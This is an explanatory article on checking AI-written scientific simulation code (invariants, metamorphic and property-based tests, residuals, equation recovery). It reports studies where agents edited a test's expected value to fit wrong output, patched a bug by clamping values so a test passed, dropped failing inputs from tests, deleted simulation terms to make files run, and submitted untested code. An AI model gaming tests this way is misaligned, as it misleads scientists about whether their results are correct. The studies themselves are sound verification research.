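In physics, many invariants (properties that every correct output must have) are conserved quantities. If the ends of the copper bar are insulated instead of held at room temperature, heat cannot leave the bar, so the total heat after ten minutes must equal the total at the start. Other invariants are bounds and symmetries. No part of the bar can become hotter than the hottest part was at the start, and a temperature profile that starts symmetric about the middle must stay symmetric. Probabilities must lie between zero and one and add to one.

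An invariant that the scientist knows independently of the equation can also expose a mistake in the derivation. In the bar that is half copper and half steel, the total heat should stay constant if the ends are insulated. But when the copper is hotter, the mistaken equation makes it lose eight units of heat at the joint for every unit the steel gains. The total falls, so the check fails even though the program solves its equation correctly.

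The same check does not catch the program that divides by Δx instead of Δx². That program moves heat too slowly, but each point still gains exactly what its neighbours lose, and the output stays symmetric and within bounds. Passing an invariant check is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. Even a program that returns zero at every point and time keeps the total heat constant, produces symmetric output and satisfies the heat equation exactly. It fails only if the tester compares the total with the heat present at the start, so it helps to choose invariants that tie the output to the input.

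Correct code can also appear to break an invariant, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*. On a common type of grid, the first and last points each represent half as much of the bar as the other points do. If a tester gives every point equal weight, a correct program will seem to gain or lose heat.

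### Comparing one run with another

A metamorphic relation links a change in the input to a change in the output. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) credits the idea to Tsong Yueh Chen in the late 1990s. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes it as

f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

where f is the program, X is the input, g is the change to the input and h is the matching change to the output. Ocean modellers often have no reference answers, but they know the symmetries of the system they simulate, and each symmetry supplies a g and an h.

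The table applies four relations to programs that calculate the variance of 4, 7, 13 and 16, which is 30.

| Change to the data | Correct effect on the variance | A fault this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the 7 to the end | Stays at 30 | Skipping the last value (21 becomes 39) |
| Convert metres to centimetres | Rises 10,000-fold | Returning the standard deviation (rises 100-fold) |
| Add 10⁹ to every value | Stays at 30 | Cancellation error (30 becomes −170.7) |
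| Include every value twice | Falls to 25.7 | Dividing by n instead of n − 1 (stays at 22.5) |

A test can miss an error if the change is poorly chosen. Reversing the list would not expose the program that skips the last value, because these four numbers are symmetric about their mean and the program would return 21 both times.

A change of units also exposes the missing exponent in the copper bar program. In metres, the program gives 93.7 degrees at the midpoint. If the tester enters the same bar in decimetres, with a length of 10, pieces of length 1 and a diffusivity of 0.011, the program gives 52.2 degrees. The missing exponent has no effect in the second run because dividing by 1 is the same as dividing by 1². Since the two results should agree, the tester can tell that something is wrong, but not which result is correct.

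Some relations predict only the direction in which the output should change. *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) describes a program that schedules oil pumping through pipelines. Nobody could work out the best schedule independently, but if electricity becomes more expensive in the afternoon, the program should schedule less pumping then. Kanewala and Bieman describe a statistical version of metamorphic testing for programs with random output. The tester might compare averages over many runs.

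### Putting the answer back into the equation

When a program solves an equation, the tester can substitute the output back into the equation and compute what is left over, called the residual, which should be close to zero everywhere. For the heated bar, whose equation is −u″ = f, the residual is −u″ − f. As with manufactured solutions, the tester only has to differentiate.

Du, Sun and Yang (2026), in *AutoNumerics*, use residuals to check solvers written by AI. Their system is a group of agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that turns a problem described in ordinary language into a working solver. When no exact solution is available, the system measures the relative residual:

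‖L(u) − f‖ / ‖f‖

Here L(u) is the left-hand side of the equation, calculated from the program's output, and the double bars denote the overall size of a function. If the equation has no source term, as with the original copper bar, f is zero, so the tester has to divide by something else, such as the size of one of the equation's terms.

The heated bar program whose diffusion coefficient is 1% too large has a relative residual of about 1% on a fine grid, so checking the residual catches a fault that a self-convergence test misses. However, the tester has to calculate the residual from the original specification, because the residual is close to zero if the program calculates it with its own wrong coefficient. In AutoNumerics, the generated solver returns its own residual, and another agent writes the equations from the user's description. The check could therefore miss a mistake that the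 solver repeats in its residual, or a mistake in the equations.

The tester should also estimate the derivatives with a different formula from the program's. If both use the central difference formula, the residual will vanish on any grid, however coarse. AutoNumerics' finite difference solver for the Burgers equation reported a residual of about 10⁻¹³. The grid error of such a method is usually far larger, which suggests that the solver used the same formula to compute the solution and its residual.

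The residual also doesn't test the conditions at the ends. The heated bar program that always sets its ends to zero returns sin(πx), whose residual is zero even when the ends should be at 1 and 2. The tester has to check the end and starting conditions separately.

Even a residual calculated properly can be small when the error is large. The Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, can be written in one dimension as

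u″ + k²u = f

Suppose k is 3.14, u is zero at both ends, and the correct solution is sin(2πx). A program that returns sin(2πx) + sin(πx) has an error as large as the solution itself, but its relative residual is only 0.03%. The residual is small because k is close to π, so the extra sin(πx) term almost satisfies the equation without any source.

Du and colleagues report results for 24 problems, four of which they could judge only by the residual. Three of those four had relative residuals of 0.1% to 0.2%, which are hard to interpret without knowing how sensitive each equation is. Of the 19 problems with an explicit exact solution, nine had errors below one part in a million. Two solvers failed badly, with errors of 61% for a fourth-order equation and 98% for a five-dimensional Helmholtz equation. The results do not include their residuals, so it is unclear whether a residual check would have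 flagged them.

The residual did help the system reject poor solvers. The system tried five methods for a pattern drifting across a plane. One had a residual above 30,000. The method it chose, which the agents had initially ranked third, had a residual of about 10⁻¹⁴.

### Letting the computer choose the inputs

A tester who picks inputs by hand may pick only easy ones. In property-based testing, the tester states a property and describes the valid inputs, and a tool searches for an input that breaks the property. *Hypothesis* (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019) traces the method to QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes introduced in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. The Hypothesis tool is the widely used equivalent for Python.

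For example, suppose a molecule can take several shapes with different energies, and a chemist asks an agent for a program that calculates what share of the molecules has each shape. The specification is the Boltzmann distribution:

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/RT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/RT)

where Eᵢ is the energy of shape i, T is the temperature in kelvin, and R is the gas constant, about 0.00831 kilojoules per mole per kelvin. The shares must add up to one. In Hypothesis, the test takes four lines:

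```python
@given(lists(integers(-1_000_000, 0), min_size=1))
def test_shares_sum_to_one(energies):
    shares = boltzmann(energies, temperature=300)
    assert abs(sum(shares) - 1) < 1e-9
```

The first line is the generator, which produces lists of whole-number energies between −1,000,000 and 0. The range is wide because quantum chemistry programs output total energies, which are about −200,000 kilojoules per mole even for a water molecule. The last line is the property, which Hypothesis checks on 100 lists by default, including edge cases that purely random numbers would rarely produce.

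If the agent has typed the formula directly into the program, the test fails almost at once. For large negative energies, the exponentials exceed the largest number that double precision can hold, and the program divides infinity by infinity. The first failing list may contain many energies, so Hypothesis shrinks it by trying shorter lists and smaller numbers, keeping any that still fail, until it can't simplify further. Here it should end with a single energy of −1,771, from which the chemist can see that the fault depends on the size of an energy and not on some combination of energies. Subtracting the lowest energy from all of them first fixes the fault without changing the shares.

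In *Falsify your Software*, Hatfield-Dodds (2020) finds the same fault in softmax, which machine learning researchers use to turn a list of numbers into probabilities. Softmax is the same formula apart from the sign and the temperature. An ordinary test on small numbers passed, but a property-based test failed and reduced the failing input to the single number 710.

The agent could also avoid the overflow but use the gas constant in kilocalories, 0.00199, with energies in kilojoules. For two shapes 5 kilojoules per mole apart at 300 kelvin, the lower one should have 88.1% of the molecules, but the program would give it 99.98%. The shares would still add up to one, so the program would pass the test. The table shows how this program and some others do on two more relations and one known answer. The last three programs avoid the overflow.

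| Program | Shares add up to one | Adding a constant to all energies changes nothing | Raising one energy lowers that share | Gives 88.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula typed directly | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong sign in the exponent | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Same share for every shape | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Gas constant in kilocalories | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

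The third relation needs a narrower generator that produces at least two shapes, with energies between, say, 0 and 20. With the wider range, many shares round to zero. Raising the energy cannot lower them further, so even a correct program would fail the test.

No relation in the table catches the wrong gas constant, because the program behaves exactly like a correct one run at a different temperature. Doubling both the energies and the temperature wouldn't expose it either. Checking against the single known answer catches this error but misses the overflow, so the chemist needs both kinds of test.

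If scientists write only one property-based test, Hatfield-Dodds advises that it save valid data, load it again and check that nothing has changed. He once spent almost a month looking for the cause of corrupted 3D model files, then found it within hours using such a test. A similar test in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, showed that converting a time to another format and back could introduce errors of up to 20 microseconds over several centuries, too much for long studies of pulsars. But these tests can miss two mistakes that cancel each other. If an agent uses 30 instead of 32 when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and back, every temperature returns unchanged.

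### Choosing relations that wrong code will break

One way to choose relations is to list the mistakes an agent could plausibly make and ask which relation each would violate. A relation that predicts whether the output rises or falls can catch a wrong sign, and a change of units can catch a missing power of a length. The tests are too weak if a program that always returns zero, or the same share for everything, would pass them all.

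Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of relation matters. They planted faults in 12 very small scientific programs and scored each relation by roughly the share of faults it exposed. Relations designed for the type of fault planted averaged 0.275, compared with 0.061 for the others. The difference was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a large effect, and even the well-matched relations missed most of the faults. These results may not carry over to a full simulation.

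A relation can also be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds mistakenly suggests testing softmax by multiplying all the inputs by a constant, which he says should leave the output roughly unchanged. For the inputs 0 and ln 3, softmax gives 0.25 and 0.75, but doubling the inputs gives 0.1 and 0.9. The test should add a constant instead, which does leave the output unchanged. In the chemist's program, doubling every energy has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the shares should change. The false test would pass a program that gives every shape the same share and fail a correct one. An agent told to make all tests pass might then break working code.

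*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers usually guess relations or extract them from existing material, so the relations may be invalid. It argues that optimisation is a rare exception because endlessly many relations can be proved mathematically. For instance, loosening a constraint can never make the best achievable result worse.

In physics, a relation often holds only under certain conditions. Rotating a simulated flow by 90 degrees should rotate the result, but only if the tester also rotates the walls and any outside forces. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes using a relation as a test only after somebody has stated its physical basis, the conditions it requires, the cases it excludes and the reason for its tolerance. Someone who knows the subject can do this without knowing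 the code.

### How well AI systems write these tests

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent test 100 Python packages, including the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1, read each package's code and documentation, inferred properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and decided which failures were real bugs. It produced 984 reports for about $5.56 each.

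The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that the AI model had ranked highest, and judged 56% to be valid bugs. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. They considered only 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, so what counted as a valid bug was somewhat unclear. Ranking the reports on a revised scale worked better, and 18 of the 21 reports with top marks were valid.

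One of the bugs was in NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution. The distribution contains only positive values, but for means of about 100 million or more, the function sometimes returned negative ones because of cancellation error. NumPy's developers accepted a patch. The agent's report suggested a more stable algorithm as one option, but its sample patch replaced negative values with zero. That would pass the test, which required only that no value be negative, but the numbers would still follow the wrong distribution.

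This study shows that agents can find real faults in widely used numerical code, but it can't show how many they missed, since nobody knows how many bugs the packages contain. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by planting 365 bugs across 100 problems in 40 Python libraries. Each bug violates a rule in the library's documentation, is missed by the library's existing tests and rarely shows up on ordinary random inputs. The agents had to write property-based tests from the documentation.

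The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs on average, and the weakest found 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% when told to test everything in the documentation, but 39.3% when asked more loosely for a failing test, because it tended to stop after one bug. A scientist should therefore ask for tests of the whole specification.

In a sample of failures under the fuller instructions, 62% came from poor generators. Half of these generators discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug. One test, for instance, excluded duplicate values when the bug affected only duplicates. The other half drew from a range that did not include the triggering values. A scientist can look for both problems by asking the agent which inputs its tests never try.

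The score of 83% probably overstates how well agents would test research code. Jing and colleagues selected bugs that property-based tests can expose, and the agents had documentation describing what the library should do. Only five of the 40 libraries are numerical or mathematical. None of the tasks resembles a simulation in which even correct output contains grid error.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the agent of Maaz and colleagues with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including compilers, databases and the machine-learning libraries JAX and PyTorch. They filed 180 bug reports. Developers have confirmed 65 new bugs and 44 that other people had also reported, and have rejected only three reports. The rest await a response. Of the reports, 156 concern wrong results rather than crashes.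 Wrong results are more dangerous in research because the program appears to work.

The rejection rate was low because the reports were heavily filtered. An AI agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before filing a report. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, only nine were real bugs. A scientist who runs an agent's tests without such filtering should expect many false alarms, and needs to know the subject well enough to recognise them.

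JAX and PyTorch are the closest of the ten programs to scientific code. They account for 50 reports, including 30 confirmed new bugs and one rejection. About half of the agent's tests for these libraries compared the output of one run with that of another run or a different library, such as NumPy. A new research program may have no second library to compare with and no reliable documentation, which supplied the property checked in 78% of the study's tests. If an agent wrote both the program and its documentation, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

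Naziri and colleagues also found that an agent can discover that certain inputs cause a failure and then leave them out of its final test. One agent did this with a PyTorch function that rearranges data for Fourier analysis, though its report mentioned the failure. A scientist should therefore read the report as well as run the tests.

Some properties were hard to test because the program's output did not show the behaviour being tested. A simulation that returns only a final temperature has the same problem, because one number is not enough to check whether heat was conserved. The scientist can ask the agent to make the program record the total heat, and the temperature at every point, after each step.

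## Can code pass its tests and still compute the wrong thing?

It can, in two main ways. The test may be based on an equation the scientist did not intend. Or the test may be sound, but the scientist then runs the program under conditions the test did not cover, or runs different code altogether.

### A source term from the wrong equation

Suppose the heated bar also loses heat to the air along its length, so the scientist wants to solve

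−u″ + 2u = f

where 2u is the heat lost at each point. The agent reverses the sign of this term and writes a program for −u″ − 2u = f, in which a warm bar gains heat from the air. It then tests the program with the manufactured solution U = sin(πx). The source term depends on which equation the agent puts U into:

Agent's equation: −U″ − 2U = (π² − 2) sin(πx)

Scientist's equation: −U″ + 2U = (π² + 2) sin(πx)

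The table shows the largest error of the faulty program with each source term.

| Spacing h | Source from the agent's equation | Source from the scientist's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0104 | 0.524 |
| 0.05 | 0.0026 | 0.512 |
| 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.509 |

With the agent's source term, the error falls by a factor of four at each refinement, so the program passes as second-order accurate. With the scientist's source term, the program converges to (π² + 2)/(π² − 2) sin(πx), or about 1.51 sin(πx), and further refinement doesn't remove the error. If the agent had dropped the term whose sign it reversed, the program would converge to about 1.20 sin(πx).

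An agent can still do the algebra, as long as it starts from the scientist's written equation and not from the program. The scientist can check the result by hand at one point. At the middle of the bar, U is 1 and −U″ is π², so the source term should be π² + 2, or 11.87. A value of 7.87 would mean the 2 was subtracted instead of added.

This doesn't help if the scientist wrote the equation down wrongly, but a relation taken from the physics may still expose the mistake. For example, losing heat to the air must make the bar cooler. If f is π² sin(πx), the peak temperature is 1 without the loss and should fall to 0.83 with it, but the faulty program gives 1.25.

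Often there is no written equation, only a request in ordinary language. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between such a request and what the program does the "intent gap", and argues for turning requests into specifications that a computer can check. He surveys early work on this, including interactive methods that use tests to establish what the user meant. But a specification can also leave things out. A scientist who asks for the steady temperature of a heated bar in a cool room has not said whether heat can leave through the ends, so a program that allows this and one that doesn't would both fit the request. Somebody has to ask the scientist which was meant. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that comparing the request with the specification cannot reveal such an omission, since the detail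 is probably missing from both.

### Recovering the equation from the code

For some simulation software, a computer can work out which equation the code solves. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MOOSE, an open-source framework from Idaho National Laboratory. A MOOSE user writes an input file made of ready-made blocks instead of programming a solver. Blocks called kernels each add one term to the equation, so the equation for the bar that loses heat needs three kernels, for −u″, 2u and f.

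Song and colleagues' software looks up each kernel in a table of the terms that kernels represent. It lists these terms, the boundary and starting conditions, the coefficients, and whether the problem changes over time. It compares this list with a reference list and scores the match from 0 to 1 as the weighted share of items that agree. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong type of boundary condition 2, and a missing source term 0.7.

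One study tested language models on 220 simulation requests, each with an expert-written input file as the reference. The models could revise their files using either feedback only on whether the file ran or a report from the software on which terms or conditions were wrong.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Running only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
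| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Running only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Running only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When feedback covered only whether the files ran, about half of those that ran did not match the intended problem well. Feedback on the equation helped, but about a third of the files that ran still scored below 0.85.

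These percentages are less precise than they look. A file counted as having run if the solver started before the first error, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some may have failed later. A file with a serious mistake can also score above the 0.85 cutoff. Under the published weights, the original heated bar problem has a total of about 7.7 (3 for the diffusion term, 2 for each end and 0.7 for the source). A file that left out the source would lose only 0.7 and score about 0.91, although the simulated bar would never warm up.

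Trying to make a file run can make its physics worse. When a block refers to something undefined, a model often deletes the block, which removes both the error message and a term of the equation. In one elasticity problem, the model deleted the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. In a separate trial on 20 difficult requests, Song and colleagues told a model to produce a simplified version if necessary, as long as it ran. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16. But when asked to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part, the model simulated only the temperature along a line and left out the carbon.

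*CFDLLMBench* (2025) finds a similar gap in fluid-flow simulations. Most of the commercial models it tested wrote Python code that ran in over 60% of cases, but they did much worse on accuracy.

To test what the score can detect, Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of input files that differed by one deliberate mistake. Every simulation converged, so convergence did not expose the mistakes. The score fell when the mistake involved a term or a boundary condition, but it could stay close to 1 when a coefficient was wrong, even if the output changed noticeably. Of 766 imperfect model-written files, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties, and these files scored 0.94 on average. Song and colleagues therefore added a second score for coefficients and material properties. In a separate set of 176 files, the second score was low for 32 files that had scored well on the first.

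The check also accepts coefficients within 10% of the reference, so it would miss the heated bar's 1% error, which a manufactured solution exposes. But if a manufactured solution is derived from the wrong equation, code with a reversed or missing term can still pass, and this check might find that error, so scientists should use both when they can.

The benchmark's final scores come from comparison with the experts' files. In ordinary use no such file exists, so a language model writes the reference list from the user's request. If the model misreads the request, the check will accept a file that contains the same mistake. However, the list is short and uses physics terms, so a scientist who doesn't know how to write a MOOSE file can still read it.

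The method needs software in which each piece of code stands for a known term. Song and colleagues got promising results on small samples from four other systems of this kind, including FEniCS and FiPy, but they consider OpenFOAM, a popular fluid-flow package, a poor fit. The method would not work on a solver that an agent writes from scratch in Fortran, which is a reason to ask the agent to use a system that suits the method where the problem allows it.

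### Scoring accuracy and intent separately

In *MOOSEnger*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe an agent, developed mainly at the laboratory behind MOOSE, that writes MOOSE input files. They tested it on ten manufactured solutions, from simple diffusion to fluid flow and heated elastic materials. The agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough for a laboratory to run locally. They derived the source terms themselves from the intended equations and gave them to the agent, so a mistake it made in the equations could not also appear in the source terms.

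A file passed on numerical accuracy if it ran and returned the manufactured solution with an error of at most 0.1. Another language model judged each file's agreement with the request by comparing it with the problem description. All ten files passed on agreement, and eight passed on accuracy.

The two verdicts differed on a diffusion problem and a fluid-flow problem. The diffusion problem fixed only the solution's slope at every edge, which does not determine its overall level, so the request also specified its average. The agent included this condition but set it up incorrectly, and the solver stopped after 50 iterations without reaching a solution. In the fluid-flow file, the agent put function names where MOOSE requires numbers, so MOOSE stopped before solving anything.

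Neither case was a simulation that ran and gave a wrong answer, so the benchmark contains no example of the failure that Song and colleagues often found. Perhaps this is because the prompts included every equation, coefficient and boundary condition. The cases do show that the model's judgment that a file matches the requested problem is weak evidence by itself, since the model passed a file with a badly implemented condition. Li and colleagues had told it to judge whether the file matched the problem, not whether the file would work.

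The accuracy limit is loose as well. The manufactured solution for one diffusion problem is sin(πx) sin(πy), whose root-mean-square size is 0.5, so an error of 0.1 is a fifth of the solution. A file with a diffusion coefficient 20% too large would pass. The agent's file had an error of only 0.00016, which rules out a fault of that size. The largest accepted error, 0.023 on a diffusion problem that changes over time, could come from coarse time steps or from a small mistake. Li and colleagues used only one grid per problem, so the results cannot show which.

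### Conditions the tests did not cover

Code can also solve the right equation correctly in every test and still fail in the research. For example, a program might calculate how much pressure water loses along a pipe. The loss is proportional to a friction factor that depends on the Reynolds number (Re), which rises with flow speed. For slow, orderly flow, the factor is 64/Re. For turbulent flow in a smooth pipe, a standard approximation is 0.316/Re^0.25, and the program might switch to it at Re = 2,300.

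Some textbooks define the friction factor as a quarter of the value used in others, so their formula for turbulent flow is 0.079/Re^0.25. If an agent combines this with 64/Re, the slow-flow formula from the other convention, its program will be exactly right for slow flow but will give a quarter of the correct pressure loss for turbulent flow. For a pipe 10 metres long and 2 centimetres wide, it gives the correct loss of 40 pascals at 5 centimetres per second, but at 50 centimetres per second it gives 494 pascals instead of 1,975. The tester may well miss this, because only the slow flow has an exact solution to test against.

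A coverage tool, which records the lines of a program that run during its tests, would show that the tests never ran the turbulent formula. The scientist could then ask the agent which inputs make those lines run and add a test that uses them. But a line that has run can still fail on other inputs, as the variance formula did. The tests should therefore cover the range of inputs planned for the research, including values on both sides of any switch between formulas. In the faulty program, the friction factor drops from 0.028 to 0.011 at Re = 2,300, when it should rise to 0.046 because turbulence increases friction.

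Good results on standard problems may not carry over to unusual ones. *PhyNiKCE* (2026) reports that existing agents for fluid-flow simulation do well on tutorial cases, but their accuracy falls to about 30% on complex cases from the research literature. One boundary condition it mentions, for total pressure, needs different settings below and above the speed of sound. An agent that copies the settings from a slow-flow tutorial could get a fast flow wrong.

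In Song and colleagues' benchmark, boundary conditions were wrong or missing in 56% to 66% of the three main models' first attempts. In one example, the request specified a surface cooled by air at 20 degrees, but the model fixed the surface itself at 20 degrees. As a result, the computed temperature near the surface was off by about 80 degrees.

A manufactured solution can show that the code for each type of boundary works, but not that the research run uses the right type in the right place. To check this, the scientist can ask for the temperature and heat flow at every boundary in that run. With air cooling, the heat flow should be proportional to the temperature difference between the surface and the air. If the surface is at exactly 20 degrees, the same as the air, and heat still flows out, the boundary condition is wrong.

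Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tests how well bugs in a solver show up in its final output. The test problem is to compute the impedance of an electrode that sends current into heart tissue, and the true value is 93.95 ohms. Dovelos put five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct solver that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. One bug left the top of the simulated region insulated instead of grounded, which gave 94.16 ohms, only 0.2% too high. Another swapped the conductivities of tissue and blood, which gave 136.7 ohms.

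All five faulty programs converged as the grid became finer, so a self-convergence test would accept them. It would also accept a solver, written by a smaller language model, that never solved the equation and was wrong by a factor of more than a million. Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CodePDE* that such a test could help choose between AI-written solvers, but these results show that it is dangerous to rely on the test alone.

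Dovelos caught all five bugs with a separate checker that works from a written specification and needs no reference answer. A voltage field with the correct boundary values gives a lower limit on the true impedance, and a current that conserves charge exactly gives an upper limit. For the swapped conductivities, the limits were 88.62 and 93.98 ohms, so the code's answer of 136.7 ohms had to be wrong. The checker rejected the insulated top directly, because the voltage there did not match the specification.

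This is stronger evidence than a test on an invented problem, because it applies to the output the scientist will use. It is also harder to obtain, because the limits require a linear, steady problem and somebody has to build the checker and write a correct specification for it. Dovelos treats the five bugs and three AI-written solvers as a case study, too small to estimate how often the method works.

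### When the research script does not use the tested code

Programs often contain a tested function and a separate script that produces the results for a paper. The script may not call the function. For example, an agent might copy an early version of the copper bar calculation into the script, then correct the missing exponent only in the function. The function would then return 52.2 degrees in the tests, while the paper would report 93.7.

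Without reading the code, a scientist can check whether the script uses the tested function. In a copy of the project, the agent makes the function stop with an error, and the scientist reruns the script. If the script still produces its results, it is not using that function.

Even a script that calls the right function can give it the wrong input. If the function expects metres and the script supplies the lengths of the bar and its pieces in centimetres, the program treats a 1-metre bar as 100 metres long, and the midpoint stays at almost exactly 100 degrees. The script may also use different options from the tests, such as a looser stopping rule. The best protection is to run a known-answer test through the whole research script, from reading the input file to saving the result, changing only the input. With the copper bar as input, the saved result should be 52.2 degrees.

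The scientist also needs to know which version of the code each test checked. MOOSEnger freezes every draft of an input file before checking it and attaches the results to that draft. A corrected draft has to pass the checks again. Scientists can do something similar by having both the tests and the research script record the code's version number. Comparing the two numbers would show whether an agent has changed the code since the tests.

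Checks on research output work regardless of which code produced it. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes how another system, ChatCFD, scores finished fluid-flow simulations on whether they conserve mass and momentum, whether the forces on the walls balance, and whether standard cases match published results. A simulation that finishes but settles into the wrong flow therefore scores lower than one that settles into the right flow.

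## What goes wrong when an AI tests its own code?

A coding agent usually tests its program before handing it over and reports that the tests passed. The scientist has to decide how much to trust that report. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines this question for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. The method divides an object into small pieces, called elements, and approximates the movement within each one with a simple function.

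Fifteen language models tried each of 17 tasks five times. The tasks covered problems such as metals that deform permanently, thin plates that bend, and solid blocks that vibrate.

### Writing programs and writing tests

Every task came with a description of what the program should compute, down to the order of the numbers in its output. In one part of the study, the models wrote each program in a single response, without running anything. A program counted as correct if its output matched a reference program's on a fixed set of inputs. In a separate part, the models wrote tests, and a test counted as sound only if the reference program passed it and a set of deliberately faulty programs all failed it.

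| Model | Sound tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs more often than any of the other 14 models, but only half of its tests were sound. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only slightly more than half the time, yet ranked third at writing tests. A scientist therefore can't assume that the model that writes the best code will also write the best tests.

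The averages hide large differences between tasks. Fable wrote a correct program in all ten attempts at the two easier versions of the plate-bending task, but none of its plate-bending tests was sound. For rubber-like materials, all of Fable's tests were sound, but only 40% of those by GPT-6 Astra, the best tester overall, were sound on one version and 60% on the other.

The score also does not separate tests that fail on correct code from tests that pass on faulty code. The models could not run their tests in this part of the study. If they had been able to, as in ordinary use, they might have corrected some of the unsound ones.

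### How agents came to submit wrong programs

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. Of 1,020 such runs, 926 ended with a submitted program. Of those programs, 249 (27%) were wrong, even though the agent had done some checking in each case.

Hamdi and colleagues had three AI models read the record of each failed run and label what was wrong with the checking. The three models assigned identical labels in 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the other 145. Many runs received more than one label.

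| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of the 249 wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% |
| Agent took general properties as proof | 70.3% |
| Program and expected answer shared an error | 28.5% |
| Agent altered the test to fit the output | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% |
| Tests were too loose to detect an error | 4.4% |

The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 55% of the cases. Both appeared in attempts at the same task, a program for vibrating solid blocks. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. The program passed that test but failed on a mesh of distorted elements. A cube is a weak test because converting between an element's own coordinates and real ones only rescales every direction by the same amount, so the result would be the same even if the program swapped the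 rows and columns of the conversion matrix.

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, checked that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the block responded correctly when moved as a whole, and that the conversion formula gave the right volume for a cube. It concluded from these results that the method was right, but its program also failed on the distorted mesh. All three checks test invariants, which a wrong program can also satisfy.

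Errors shared by the code and its tests are harder to deal with because adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. In one run, Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, wrote a program for a metal that gets stronger as it deforms permanently. The model misinterpreted one material parameter and made the same mistake when calculating the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

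A hardening parameter is easy to misread. Suppose a metal has a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and starts to deform permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals. The specification gives a hardening parameter of 20 gigapascals, meaning the rise in stress for each unit of permanent strain. At a total strain of 1%, the stress should be 409 megapascals. If the agent takes the parameter to be the rise in stress for each unit of total strain, it gets 425. The units are the same and both numbers look reasonable. If the agent also calculates the test's expected answer from its own reading, it will get 425 again and the test will pass. Testing at other strains won't reveal the mistake. The same problem occurs when a Bayesian program and its simulator share a mistake.

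The scientist can expose this error by using the definition. Permanent strain remains after the load is removed, so the scientist can have the program output that strain and then divide the rise in stress by it. A correct program gives 20 gigapascals, but the faulty one gives 22.2.

In another run, Kimi K3 wrote a program to model a metal that yields earlier when pushed after being pulled. Its test was correct at first, but the program's stress didn't match the expected value, so the agent replaced that value with a calculation that agreed with the wrong output. The altered test passed, but the unchanged program failed three of five benchmark checks.

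GPT-5.6 Luna's program for the same task had passed its tests, but the agent then changed how the program updated the permanent strain and submitted the new version untested. The revised program produced a negative total for accumulated permanent strain, which is impossible because that total can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 such cases came from one of the two agent setups, which required only that the agent's latest run had finished without an error, not that the agent was submitting the code it had just run.

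GPT-5.6 Luna also wrote the loosest test, which allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The submitted program failed all six benchmark checks.

These percentages describe only failed runs. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested just as narrowly, so the 73.1% does not show how much narrow testing raises the risk of failure. The AI judges also saw the reference program and the benchmark results. A judge that knows a program failed on distorted elements can easily call the lack of such a test a weakness. The judges' agreement before the final decision varied by label, from 0.55 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs while writing the definitions, but AI models made the final classifications.

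### A tester that cannot see the code

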